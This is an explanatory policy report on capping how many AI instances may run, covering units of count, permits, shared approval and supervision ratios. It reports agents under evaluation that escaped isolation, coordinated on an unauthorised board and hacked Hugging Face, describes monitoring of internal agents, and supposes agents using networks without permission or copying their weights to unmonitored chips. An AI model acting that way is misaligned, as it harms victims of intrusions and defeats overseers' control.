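# Limiting how many powerful AI systems may run: caps, permits and approval by several governments

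## What would it mean to cap the number of AI systems?

A deployment cap limits how much of a powerful AI system may operate at once. It might apply to running copies of a program, the chips they run on, or the robots they control. Governments have so far relied mostly on other measures for advanced AI, such as safety tests and reporting duties for the companies that build it, and limits on quantity exist mainly as proposals.

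### Models, copies and chips

Modern AI systems are neural networks, which use very large sets of numbers called weights to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. During training, a developer repeatedly adjusts the weights until the network scores well on its tasks. The finished weights, stored as a file, make up the model. Inference is running the model to produce output.

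The computation used to train an AI model is usually measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. In *Keep the Future Human*, an essay that argues for hard limits on AI, Aguirre (2025) put the training of the leading models of the time at 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Nvidia's H100, a chip for AI data centres, runs at about 10^15 FLOP/s, and analysts convert other chips into "H100-equivalents" based on their relative speed. Ten thousand H100s at full speed would perform 10^25 FLOP in about twelve days and 10^26 in nearly four months. In practice they would take longer, because no cluster sustains its rated speed.

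Once the weights exist, they can run on many machines. An instance is a single run of a model, with its own task and its own context (the text and data it is working from), and one model can have a great many instances at once. An agent is an instance, or several working together, that pursues a task over many steps with tools such as a web browser or a code editor. In Aguirre's small example of instances working together, one drafts several solutions to a maths problem, another checks them and a third combines the results.

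Copying a model costs almost nothing, but running the copy is expensive. A model with 400 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up about 800 gigabytes, which fits on one ordinary disk. By Aguirre's rough estimate, GPT-4 in its original form needed about 3 × 10^15 FLOP/s, or three H100s, to produce text at the pace of human thought, and Llama 405B, a later model of similar quality, needed as little as a tenth of that. At the lower figure, 10,000 H100s could run about 33,000 copies at once.

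Both estimates may well be too high. A common rule of thumb, two operations per weight for each token (a word or part of one), gives a figure for Llama about fifty times lower again, although chips run far below their rated speed when they generate text. But according to Aguirre, models that reason at length before they answer use hundreds or thousands of times more computation. There is therefore no fixed ratio of copies to chips, but every copy needs chips, and an H100 costs about $40,000, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. Aguirre compares large amounts of computation to enriched uranium, which is also scarce, costly and hard to produce.

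### Capability, training and operation

A rule about powerful AI can limit what a model is able to do, how much computation goes into making it, or how much of it runs. People who discuss "AI limits" often mean only one of these.

*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) proposes a limit on capability. Regulators would measure an agent's "agency level", roughly its capacity to act on its own, and set a maximum beyond which developers must halt development or deployment. The rule would apply to each agent separately, so it would not limit how many agents could run below the maximum.

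*Training.* Limits on training use computation as a stand-in for capability. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, and gives its developer extra duties. A US executive order, since revoked, required companies to report models above 10^26 FLOP. Both rules let companies exceed the threshold if they meet these requirements. Aguirre instead proposes a hard cap on the total computation behind any model's output, starting at 10^27 FLOP.

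*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compared the EU, US and UK regimes and found that none of them attaches any obligation to inference. This gap matters more than it once did because developers can now make a trained model more capable by having it try a problem many times or reason for longer. In Ansari's illustration, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a system that answers in a single pass might take only 10^24 in one that uses more computation per answer. The second system would fall below both the EU and US thresholds.

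*Operation.* Under the rules described so far, the owner of a model that has passed every safety test and stayed under every training threshold may start one instance or ten million. A deployment cap limits that number for as long as the model runs.

Aguirre's essay also proposes a limit on operation, but it would restrict the size of each AI system rather than the number of systems. The computing speed behind a model's output could not exceed 10^20 FLOP/s, equal to about 100,000 H100s. A single system would include all the networks and software connected within it. A hundred companies could still each run a system at the limit, so capping the quantity of AI would also require a limit on the total for a company, a country or the world.

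### Four forms of limit

The simplest cap is a fixed limit. Hypothetically, a government might allow at most one million instances of models above some level of ability to run on its territory at once. Once that limit is reached, anyone who wants to start another instance must wait until an existing one stops.

Under per-unit approval, each additional system, machine or block of computing capacity needs permission before it may run. The authority doesn't have to set a total in advance, because the total is whatever it has allowed so far. Aguirre describes a version in which the hardware enforces the licence. The chip performs only a set amount of inference under each licence, and then the user must obtain a new one. If the amounts are small, licensing becomes nearly continuous, and the authority can turn a model off by withholding the next licence.

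Tradable permits, also known as cap-and-trade, fix a total and let holders buy and sell shares of it. If a country issues 1,000 permits, each allowing one block of chips to run, a bank that holds twenty but needs only twelve can sell the other eight to a hospital, and the number of blocks in operation never exceeds 1,000. *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario from AI Futures Project, applies this idea to chips and robots. It recommends a deal between the United States and China to delay the development of AI far more capable than humans.

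The remaining form is a ceiling on the chips or the computing speed that running systems use. A treaty might bar any country from having more than five million H100-equivalents switched on for inference. This is a choice of unit, and a government could combine it with a fixed total, with permission for each data centre, or with trade. The choice has a large effect because a ceiling on hardware limits copies only indirectly. If engineers cut the computation needed for each answer to a tenth, the same chips can run ten times as many copies without breaking the rule.

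### Approving a design or approving each unit

Product regulation often works by type approval: an authority examines a design once, and the manufacturer may then make any number of copies. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed something close to this for AI in June 2026. *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026) outlines the proposal. Outside testers would examine models above a threshold of computation, and governments could block or reverse the deployment of any model that the testers judged to pose an unacceptable risk of cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, or automated research that could accelerate the other three. A model that passed could run in any number of copies.

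Under per-unit approval, the thousandth copy of an AI system needs its own permission, even if it is identical to the first 999. This limits the number of copies only if the authority can refuse one because enough are already running, regardless of its design. Aviation regulators certify each aircraft as well as its design, but the individual certificate concerns the aircraft's condition, and inspectors don't withhold it because too many aircraft are already flying.

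An authority that withdraws a type approval puts every copy of that system in breach at once. If it licenses each unit separately, refusing new licences leaves the existing units running, so the authority can reduce the total only if licences expire or it has a separate power to revoke them.

### Approval by more than one country

Either kind of approval can be national or shared. The United States came close to a national licence for two models in June 2026. Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department told Anthropic it could no longer provide its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to any foreign person without a licence. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time (Biometric Update, *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*), so it shut both models off for everyone for 18 days.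 The requirement restricted who could use the models and set no limit on the number of copies. It was also one government's rule, and the US government could still allow its own companies as much AI as it liked.

Cross-jurisdiction approval is permission that takes effect only when authorities of more than one country have given it. Under a national scheme, a government that holds back has no assurance that its rival is doing the same, since the rival can license more of its own systems. If each additional system needs both governments' approval, neither can lawfully expand alone.

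Aguirre mentions a way to build this into the metered licences described above. The chip would run only after receiving signed messages from N out of M authorities. If two out of two governments must sign, each has a veto, but if three out of five must sign, any three can approve an addition over the objections of the other two.

Shared approval is stricter than an agreement on common standards. In a commentary summarised in PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr suggest that countries such as India, Japan and Brazil make access to their combined markets conditional on safety tests and independent audits. A company that refused would lose customers in those countries, but it could still run its model elsewhere. Many treaties work in a similar way, with each state enforcing agreed rules on its own territory and giving permission without waiting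 for other states to do the same.

### The law in late 2026

No known law or treaty limits how many instances of a general-purpose model may run at once. Public reporting up to November 2026 describes many new AI measures, but none sets such a limit. A local or obscure rule could have gone unreported, but a national cap would be hard to miss.

The American measures closest to a cap concern the release of particular models. The administration restricted Anthropic's models in June and also asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 temporarily. ARI's *A Federal Framework for Governing Frontier AI* describes the result as a de facto licensing scheme. Official policy, however, favors voluntary measures. An executive order in June set up a voluntary arrangement for companies to share models with federal evaluators, and Koonin notes in a paper on AI regulation that the order forbids reading it as authority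 for mandatory licensing. In September several large companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), the accord's terms are all voluntary and cover internal controls, outside audits and oversight by a board committee.

International measures have gone no further towards limiting the number of AI systems. A non-binding declaration led by France, reported in November in Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*, commits its signatories to work on risk management, accountability and sharing information about serious incidents. Biometric Update surveyed the rules for AI agents ahead of a UN General Assembly meeting set for December 15. It found governments working on how to identify agents, secure them and hold them to account, but mentioned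 no cap on their number.

Published proposals go further, but they also rarely count AI systems. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, including draft treaties, for verifying or enforcing international AI agreements. Four give numerical thresholds, all in FLOP, FLOP/s or numbers of chips. Two of the eight would also cap chip production. None of these schemes is close to operation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) places international proposals at the conceptual or early negotiating stage and notes that they rely on tools, such as meters built into chips, that are not yet good enough.

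The preference for hardware is practical, because inspectors can find and count chips and robots, but there is no agreed way to tell where one running AI system ends and the next begins.

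## Why limit how many systems run, and not only how capable each one is?

Safety tests examine one system at a time, but several of the effects that worry people grow with the number of systems running. A thousand instances can try out a thousand research ideas at once, or search a thousand companies' networks for weaknesses. They can also do more people's jobs, and whoever is responsible for them has more to watch. On this view, a government has reason to limit how many systems run even if each model is safe enough to release. The argument's strength depends partly on how many instances the world's chips can run.

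### From chips to instances

An instance works by producing tokens, and a given stock of chips can produce only so many per second. Dividing that total by the pace of a single instance gives the number that can run at the same time:

*concurrent instances = chips × tokens per second per chip ÷ tokens per second per instance*

Suppose, for illustration, that a company has 100,000 chips, each chip produces 1,000 tokens per second across all the instances it serves, and each instance needs 50 tokens per second. The chips then produce 100 million tokens per second, enough for 2 million instances, or 20 per chip. That is about six times as many per chip as Aguirre's lower estimate implies. At 10 tokens per second each, the same chips could run 10 million instances, but each would take five times as long to do its work.

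Output per chip is the hardest input to estimate. A chip serves many instances at once and must hold each one's context in memory, so an agent that has been reading documents for hours uses memory that could hold several short conversations. *Is a compute crunch coming?*, by the research institute Epoch AI, estimates how many tokens the world's chips can produce and projects that the coming shortage will be worst for agents with long contexts.

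Few companies publish how many tokens they process, but measurements exist for OpenAI's API, through which other companies' software calls its models. Use rose from 6 billion tokens a minute in October 2025 to 15 billion in late March 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Is Using So Much Energy That Computing Firepower Is Running Out*. The later figure equals 250 million tokens per second, or 5 million instances at 50 tokens per second each. The actual number of instances was probably lower, because such totals usually include the text that models read as well as the text they write, and agents read a great deal. But the figure excludes ChatGPT and OpenAI's internal use.

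For now, a shortage of computing power acts as a partial cap on how many AI systems can run. The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute* describes how GitHub, Anthropic and the coding company Windsurf all changed their usage limits in the spring of 2026, as agents used up computing power faster than the industry could add it. But each new data centre raises that cap. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the world's stock of AI chips, measured in H100-equivalents, tripled in 2025. All else equal, the number of instances those chips could run would have tripled too.

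### Research, attacks, jobs and supervision

One argument for limiting how many systems run is that running more AI systems that help build better AI could bring dangerous systems sooner. Anthropic published a small demonstration of AI systems doing research in April 2026. Nine agents worked in parallel on an open problem in AI safety, proposing hypotheses, running experiments and sharing their findings on a forum. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that after a combined 800 hours of work, which cost about $18,000, the agents had closed 97% of the performance gap that the task measured. Two human researchers closed 23% in a week.

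The result shows why the number of agents matters. Nine agents working without a break could finish all 800 hours in under four days, at about $22 per agent-hour. The agents had perhaps eight to ten times as many working hours as the two people, so we can't conclude that an agent is a better researcher than a person. The task also had a numerical score, which much research lacks.

Returns may fall quickly as a company adds more agents. The investor Tunguz, commenting on figures that OpenAI published in September 2026, wrote that 40 times the spending on computing power had bought three times the hours of work. People also had to step in on more than half of the successful tasks that took four to eight hours. Spending is only a rough measure of the number of agents, since a company can also spend more on each one, but the figures are evidence against assuming that ten times the agents will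 do ten times the research.

In the best-known case of many agents acting together, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, in July 2026. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the hack lasted several days and that the agents coordinated it on an unauthorised message board. According to METR's figures, as summarised in noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

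That is nearly sixty messages per agent, too many for any person to have followed the whole exchange as it happened. We can't tell from these figures whether 70 agents would have managed the same break-in, but a group large enough to cause serious trouble can be small by industry standards. On the illustrative inputs above, 1,200 agents would fit on 60 chips, or on 600 if each chip were ten times slower. A national cap of a few million instances would not have prevented the attack.

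*How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (Denain, Ho and Sevilla, 2025) estimates how many workers AI could stand in for by comparing the number of tokens AI systems process each day with the number a person would use in reading, thinking and writing. One estimate in the article is 7 million digital workers. Its summary says OpenAI has the computing power for "tens of millions", though only on a narrow set of tasks.

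Other estimates are similar. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) estimates that the world's compute could support 6.8 million AI workers, each producing about 100 tokens per second, or 57.6 million in a 160-hour month. Milkweed's *Compute as People* starts from about 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 and assumes that one H100 can do an hour of expert work in half an hour. If every chip did only this work, together they would match the labour of 8 million people, compared with roughly a billion knowledge workers.

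These numbers are rough because, as *AI energy forecasts may be missing large-scale inference* points out, nobody has measured well how many tokens a unit of useful work takes. If the stock of chips tripled every year and nothing else changed, the number of workers would grow from 8 million and pass a billion during 2029, though they could still do only the tasks that models can handle.

The last reason to limit how many systems run is supervision, and Anthropic has published some figures on it. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026 on the company's most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. An automated monitor checked every action before it took effect. It analysed more than a billion decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000, or about 21,000 in total. A second system later reviewed the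 agents' records and flagged about 100,000 of them a week for further automated review, and about 50 cases a week reached a person.

So people looked at one case a week for every 600 agents. This may be enough if the automated systems catch what matters, but the published figures don't show how many harmful actions both systems missed. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that human review of code has already become the new bottleneck at the company. If Anthropic doubled the number of agents, it would have to find more reviewers or leave a larger share of the checking to other AI systems.

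### Spending chips on better answers

An owner can use extra chips to run more instances, but can also use them to get better answers from the same model, through longer reasoning or repeated attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. A model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts would then have about a 95% chance of solving it at least once in 300 attempts. This helps only if someone can recognise the right answer. It is quick to check whether a program runs or a break-in worked, but there is no such quick test for a business plan. In practice the gain is also smaller, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes.

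If the 2 million instances in the earlier example each worked on a different problem of this kind, together they would solve about 20,000. If they instead worked in groups of 300, they could take on about 6,700 problems and solve nearly all of them. The owner would get fewer solutions but could choose which problems to solve, which may be far more useful to an attacker with one target or a laboratory stuck on one obstacle.

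This makes it hard to regulate capability and quantity separately. A model that falls below a capability limit when regulators test it with little computation may exceed that limit when a customer runs it on many chips. An owner can also obey a cap on the number of instances while giving each one more computation. A ceiling on chips limits both the number of instances and the computation available to them, which is another reason to prefer it to a cap on instances.

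### Limiting training instead

Some researchers who favour strict limits on AI would restrict training rather than the number of systems running. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, argues that governments should prevent the training of dangerous models because containing them afterwards is much harder. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could destroy humanity, and the plan builds on a draft treaty that Scher and colleagues published in 2025. States would prohibit training above a certain amount of computation (a later section covers proposed thresholds) and move all but small clusters of chips into monitored data centres. Existing models could keep running in any number, because Barnett does not consider them catastrophically dangerous.

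Training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, and a cluster that large is hard to hide. Running the model takes only a few chips. If a dangerous model already exists, inspectors therefore have to find every small cluster that could run it and monitor what its chips are doing. Deleting the model wouldn't solve this problem, because weights are so easy to copy that even a government that had destroyed every copy could not prove it to a rival.

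Deployment caps seem poorly suited to containing models that can cause a catastrophe with only a handful of chips. A cap that missed one chip in a hundred would still slow the replacement of office workers reasonably well, but a catastrophic model could run on the chips the cap missed.

But a limit on training weakens over time, because developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less computation. Barnett cites estimates that the amount needed falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If a model takes 100,000 chips to train today, then in two years a training run of the same length would need about 11,000 chips to produce an equally capable model at the slow rate, and fewer than 30 at the fast rate. Barnett acknowledges that governments would have to keep lowering the threshold and also restrict research. Barnett also accepts that they may need to monitor inference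 if models can become dangerous by running for longer, although running them that long may take so many chips that it would only be possible in data centres that are already monitored.

A training limit also doesn't address the effects of existing models, such as society's growing dependence on AI. This matters to Barnett's own plan, because Barnett lists dependence among the developments that could take away governments' option of restraining AI, and rates it as difficult to reverse. Hospitals, banks and ministries that run on AI will resist switching it off. Their dependence grows with the amount of AI in use, regardless of limits on training.

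### Moving chips from research to customers

In 2026 much of the discussion in the United States turned to "pacing", or deliberately slowing the development of more capable AI. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, published in December, sorts many of the proposals into those that restrict inputs to AI research, such as computing power, and those that delay the release of new models. Neither approach limits how many copies of a released model may run, and some restrictions on research inputs would increase that number.

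The clearest example is *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), from AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2040*. It proposes that AI companies log everything they run on their chips, sort it by purpose, and publish the share of computing used for each purpose. An independent auditor would verify these figures. The companies would then limit the share used to make AI more capable, including experiments, data preparation, training, and the company's own AI agents when they help with any of these. The freed chips would go to customers, safety research and systems that watch for misuse.

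In their example, capabilities research falls from 64% of a company's computing power to 19%, and the share for customers rises from 19% to 51%. For a company with 100,000 chips, at the illustrative speeds used above, the number of instances serving customers would rise from 380,000 to just over a million. The total number of instances would rise by less, because the computing power used for research also ran agents, but the plan would still increase deployment, which is the opposite of what a deployment cap is meant to do.

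Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% limit on capabilities research from January 2027 would add about a year before an "intelligence explosion", a runaway acceleration of AI research by AI. They expect this delay to be too short to prevent AI from taking control, and want governments to use it to set up something more durable, possibly the plan in *AI 2040*. That plan includes permits for chips and robots, so Larsen and Dean could end up supporting more deployment first and a cap on it later.

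The scheme depends on distinguishing capabilities research from other work. Larsen and Dean admit that capabilities research is hard to define and that many cases are borderline. A customer may also be an AI developer that uses rented agents to do the research the seller has given up. Anthropic has begun to disclose how it uses its computing power. Mint reports that about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development in one week of July went to safety work.

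*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), an earlier and blunter proposal from the same group, suggests that the US government require companies to use at least 70% of their computing power to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research whose code and results they publish, which would leave at most 5% for everything else. The government could raise the customers' share to 100% to pause the improvement of leading models altogether. The customers' share is a minimum for deployment, so a company could satisfy it by running as many copies as its chips allow.

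Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, reach a similar view from a more optimistic starting point. They write for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, and are not sure that the benefits of pacing outweigh its drawbacks. One of their tests for any new policy is that it should slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and ideally speed it up. If automated research crossed a danger threshold, they would encourage companies to move resources from the riskiest research to making automation safer or bringing the benefits of existing AI to more people.

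Supporters of a deployment cap and those who don't support one differ mostly in where they expect the danger to come from. If it comes from AI systems building better AI systems, a company's research agents are a concern but its customer service agents are not, so moving chips from research to customer service makes everyone safer. But for someone who worries about lost jobs or dependence on AI, the same move makes things worse. It would also put more agents in the hands of people outside the company, some of whom will use them for attacks.

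### Limiting how far AI surpasses people

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, proposes another kind of limit. The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote it with its president, Greg Brockman, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). They call for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", which could loosen as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. Developers would also have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds.

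Altman and Brockman would set these thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, which they describe as the closest thing available to a model's IQ. To pass the first threshold, a developer would have to meet criteria focused on whether people can still monitor the model. The thresholds concern how capable each model is, and they propose no limit in the essay on how many systems may run.

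OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) proposed an international authority for the most powerful AI projects. Among other powers, the authority could place "restrictions on degrees of deployment", though the company did not explain what it meant by "degrees".

Altman and Brockman's main reason for a limit is that people may be unable to control something vastly beyond their understanding. A large number of systems can also be beyond anyone's understanding, even if each one is not. For example, any one of the 70,000 messages on the agents' board in July may have been easy enough to read, but that doesn't mean anyone could follow them all.

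### When one instance is enough

The main objection to a deployment cap is that a single sufficiently capable instance may be dangerous. If one long conversation could teach a competent group to make a deadly virus, a cap that allows millions of instances would not prevent it. Nor would a cap stop an instance from copying its own weights to chips that nobody monitors. Governments can prevent such harms only by keeping these models from being built, removing the dangerous ability, or controlling who has access.

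One reason to limit the number is that fewer instances mean fewer chances for something to go wrong. Suppose each instance had a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing a disaster, independently of the others. With a million instances, the chance of at least one disaster in a year would be about 63%. With half a million it would be about 39%, and with 10,000 about 1%. The cap would therefore have to be extremely low to make the risk small.

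The independence assumption is doubtful as well. Copies of a model share the same weights, so if one would turn against its users in a certain situation, the others probably would too. The number of copies running then matters less to whether such a failure happens and more to how much damage it does, because the same flaw could appear in 2 million copies at once instead of 200.

Limiting the number of running systems is most useful where harm builds up gradually, and job loss is the clearest case. Even a very capable instance produces a limited number of tokens per second, and a firm can't replace its accounts department with an instance that is already in use elsewhere. A cap in the millions would directly limit how quickly AI takes over paid work. It would also hold back cheap medical advice, legal help and software, which is why the Institute for Progress writers would object to it.

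Supervision also depends on how much people review relative to the number of agents. Anthropic's figure is one case reviewed per week for every 600 agents. If a regulator required one for every 100, the company could comply by hiring more reviewers or running fewer agents. Such a rule would cap the number of agents without anyone having to choose a total.

The case for limiting the number of running systems is weaker for AI research. More agents help, but the returns may fall steeply, and a developer that has reached its quota can use more computation on each answer. Most running instances also have nothing to do with AI research. Larsen and Dean propose limiting the chips that a developer devotes to research, which would target AI research more directly.

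A cap helps against attacks only if it is set low enough. An attacker with more agents can work on more targets at once, but the number of agents involved is small. A national limit of one million instances might protect many office jobs, but it would still allow more than 800 groups as large as the one on the July message board.

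## What would count as one system?

A cap on the number of AI systems needs a rule for what counts as one. Depending on the rule, the same data centre might hold one system, 12,500 or 2 million. The rule also affects how owners can get round the cap and how quickly the cap loosens.

### Why AI systems are hard to count

Even an ordinary chatbot is hard to count. A large model's weights are loaded into the memory of a group of chips, and this copy serves many users at once. The chips process conversations in batches, computing one token for every conversation in the batch before computing the next. *How Hungry is AI?* (2025), which estimates the energy and water that AI models use, assumes eight requests in a batch. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) points out that a conversation can also move between chips in data centres on several continents. An inspector at one of these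 data centres could count the chips but would find no object that corresponds to one user's assistant.

The number of running agents can change from minute to minute. Arbel and colleagues cite Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model that can direct up to 100 sub-agents on a complex task. If 1,000 users each gave it such a task, the number of agents could rise from 1,000 to 101,000 and fall back within the hour.

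Agents can also split, merge and pause. An owner who copies an agent's whole conversation along with its weights has two agents with an equal claim to be the original. Two agents can share a memory, so that each continues the other's work. A paused agent is a saved file that uses no chip time until someone resumes it. Counting paused agents toward a cap would mean counting idle files, but if the cap ignores them, an owner can keep ten million agents in storage and run whichever million are useful at the moment.

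One product may combine several models. Srinivasan (2026) describes systems in which a main agent splits a request into subtasks and passes them to specialised agents, often from different companies. If five companies handled parts of one request, each might report a running system, although the user would think they were using one assistant.

Philosophers also disagree about what the individual is in such cases. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) discusses several candidates, including the model, the hardware that runs it, and the model as it runs in one conversation on whatever hardware. The philosopher David Chalmers prefers the "thread", which continues even when a provider switches the conversation from one model to another. The paper argues instead that each model in such a conversation is a separate individual. If half of 2 million conversations switched models once, there would be 2 million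 individuals on Chalmers's view and 3 million on the paper's.

Practical surveys haven't settled the matter. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) combines elements of several existing definitions of "agent" and explicitly declines to choose among them.

### Identifying AIs by their owners and goals

Law professors Arbel and Salib and philosopher Goldstein approached the problem of counting AI systems through liability. They imagine a household in 2030 that asks a Claude agent to improve a slow internet connection. The agent starts seventeen copies of itself. Some consult a service that runs on GPT-7, while small Qwen models probe nearby routers and the family's Alexa coordinates with the group. Three months later the FBI arrives because the household has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. By then the Qwen instances no longer exist, and nobody can establish whose agent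 approved the connection.

It is unclear whether this story contains eighteen Claudes or one. Counting by model doesn't settle the question, because Alexa runs on a custom version of Claude.

Arbel and colleagues distinguish "thin" identity, which connects an AI's action to a responsible human, from "thick" identity, which groups AIs into lasting agents, each with a coherent set of goals. They think the law will need both, because owners can't supervise every decision and the law will sometimes have to deter the AI itself, for instance by confiscating money it needs for its task. Such a penalty works only if it falls on the agent whose goals it would frustrate.

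The paper illustrates this with identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna for Betty's crimes won't deter Betty, so the law must treat them as two agents. But if each is content as long as either of them gets what she wants, one can take the punishment while the other carries on. The law must then treat them as a single agent and punish both.

By the same reasoning, the eighteen Claudes are one agent if each only wants somebody to fix the internet, and eighteen if each wants to be the one that fixes it. Nobody can reliably read such goals from a model's weights. A model may not even behave consistently when its weights stay the same. A LessWrong post, *different senses in which two ais can be the same*, gives the example of a model trained one way to write code and another way to write critiques. If the model can tell which setting it is in, it may be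 more useful to think of it as two agents.

*How to Count AIs* proposes a new legal entity, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp, which humans would own and AIs would run. The owner's name would go on a public register. An AI manager would receive a private cryptographic key that lets it act for the A-corp, and could issue tokens giving other AIs limited permissions, such as spending up to $100. A bank or supplier would check each token against the register before dealing with the AI that presents it. Investigators could later trace any action back through the tokens to the A-corp and its owner, without deciding how many AIs took part.

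Arbel and colleagues expect thick identity to emerge from this arrangement. The A-corp would own the computing power its AIs need to run. A manager that gave full control to an AI with different goals could lose everything the A-corp had, so it would share control only with AIs it trusted. A-corps that chose badly would run out of money and computing power. The ones that survived would behave like single agents with stable goals.

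This prediction concerns a market that doesn't exist yet. It assumes that AIs respond to incentives roughly as firms do, and it requires broad participation. The three expect that some AIs will present false credentials and that some customers will prefer not to check them, so they think the law should eventually require registration and make businesses verify it.

With a register of A-corps, a government would know whom to give a quota to and whom to punish for exceeding it. But the register would not show how much AI is running, because the scheme is designed so that nobody has to count the AIs inside an A-corp. One A-corp might run three instances and another three million. If a government capped the number of A-corps, owners would put more AI into each one.

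Arbel and colleagues briefly mention licences that would tie an A-corp's size to its record of trustworthiness, but a regulator would still need a unit of size. Based on their argument, that unit would probably be computing power. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026), a summary of the proposal, stresses that an A-corp's assets are visible to the law and can be confiscated.

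### Seven possible units

The company in the earlier example has 100,000 chips, which serve 2 million instances, or sessions, and produce 100 million tokens per second. Suppose the chips are H100-equivalents with a combined rated speed of 10^20 FLOP/s, and every session runs the same model. If eight chips hold each copy of the weights, the company has 12,500 loaded copies, each serving 160 sessions.

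*Models.* The number of models shows how many different systems regulators have to test. Developers could report it easily, although a rule would have to say whether a model counts as new after a customer trains it further. The number doesn't measure how widely models are used, since one model may have ten users or a billion.

*Loaded copies.* This is the number of places where a model is running, which matters to anyone who wants to switch it off or protect its weights from theft. The operator's software tracks this number, but an outsider would need access to that software to see it. The number also depends on how much engineers compress the model. At one byte per weight, a model with 400 billion weights takes up 400 gigabytes and fits on eight H100s, which have 80 gigabytes of memory each. At half a byte per weight, it fits on four, so the company in the example could have 25,000 copies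 on the same chips.

The number of concurrent sessions comes closest to what most people mean by the number of AIs, and to the number of workers that AI might replace. Shiller (2026) makes a similar choice in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, which forecasts how many AI systems might seem to deserve moral consideration. If one model on one group of chips played a hundred different virtual friends, Shiller would count a hundred, because users would meet a hundred different friends.

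Only the operator can see all its sessions, and it still has to decide what to count. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reports that Anthropic tried to create a framework for tracking its own agents before it published the figure of about 30,000. Another company's framework might give a different number for the same activity. In a count of sessions, a slow, simple chatbot also counts the same as a fast AI system that programs at an expert level.

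Counting tokens per second would measure output, and companies that charge by the token already meter it. But the amount of text in a token varies between models. *Weighted Memory Tree* (2026), which tested memory methods for agents on three families of models, warns that its combined token total can't be used to compare the models, because each family divides text differently. A rule would also have to count reading and writing separately. Models usually read much faster than they write, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). And a token from a stronger model may be worth far more than one from a weaker model.

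*FLOP/s.* A limit on computing speed applies whatever the chips are running. Shiller notes that counting operations avoids the question of where one AI ends and another begins, but that the result depends heavily on how busy the chips are. A regulator could instead use the manufacturer's published speed rating. But that rating leaves out memory speed, and a chip generating text spends much of its time fetching weights from memory. Nvidia's H200 has the same rated speed as the H100, but its memory is about 40% faster, so it can generate more text while counting the same toward a FLOP/s limit.

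Inspectors can count the chips in a building and compare the total with sales records. Converting the total to H100-equivalents adjusts for differences in chip speed, but it doesn't reflect improvements in software. It also doesn't show whether a chip is training a model, serving customers or forecasting the weather.

A robot has a body and can carry a serial number, so its maker, its owner and an inspector can all count it. The number of robots is a reasonable guide to how much physical work AI can do. It leaves out software that runs only on servers, which Shiller expects to greatly outnumber robots. It also doesn't show how capable each robot is, which may depend on a model in a distant data centre.

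### What a 50% cut would change

If the government ordered the company to halve its total, the effect would depend on the unit:

| Unit | Before | After | What the company could still run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 1 | 1 or 0 | Everything or nothing |
| Loaded copies | 12,500 | 6,250 | About 2 million sessions, with 16 chips per copy |
| Sessions | 2 million | 1 million | Faster or more capable sessions on the same chips |
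| Tokens per second | 100 million | 50 million | 2 million sessions at half speed, or fewer sessions of a larger model |
| FLOP/s | 10^20 | 5 × 10^19 | About 1 million sessions, or more on chips with faster memory |
| Chips | 100,000 | 50,000 | About 1 million sessions, until software improves |
| Robots | 0 | 0 | Everything, as before |

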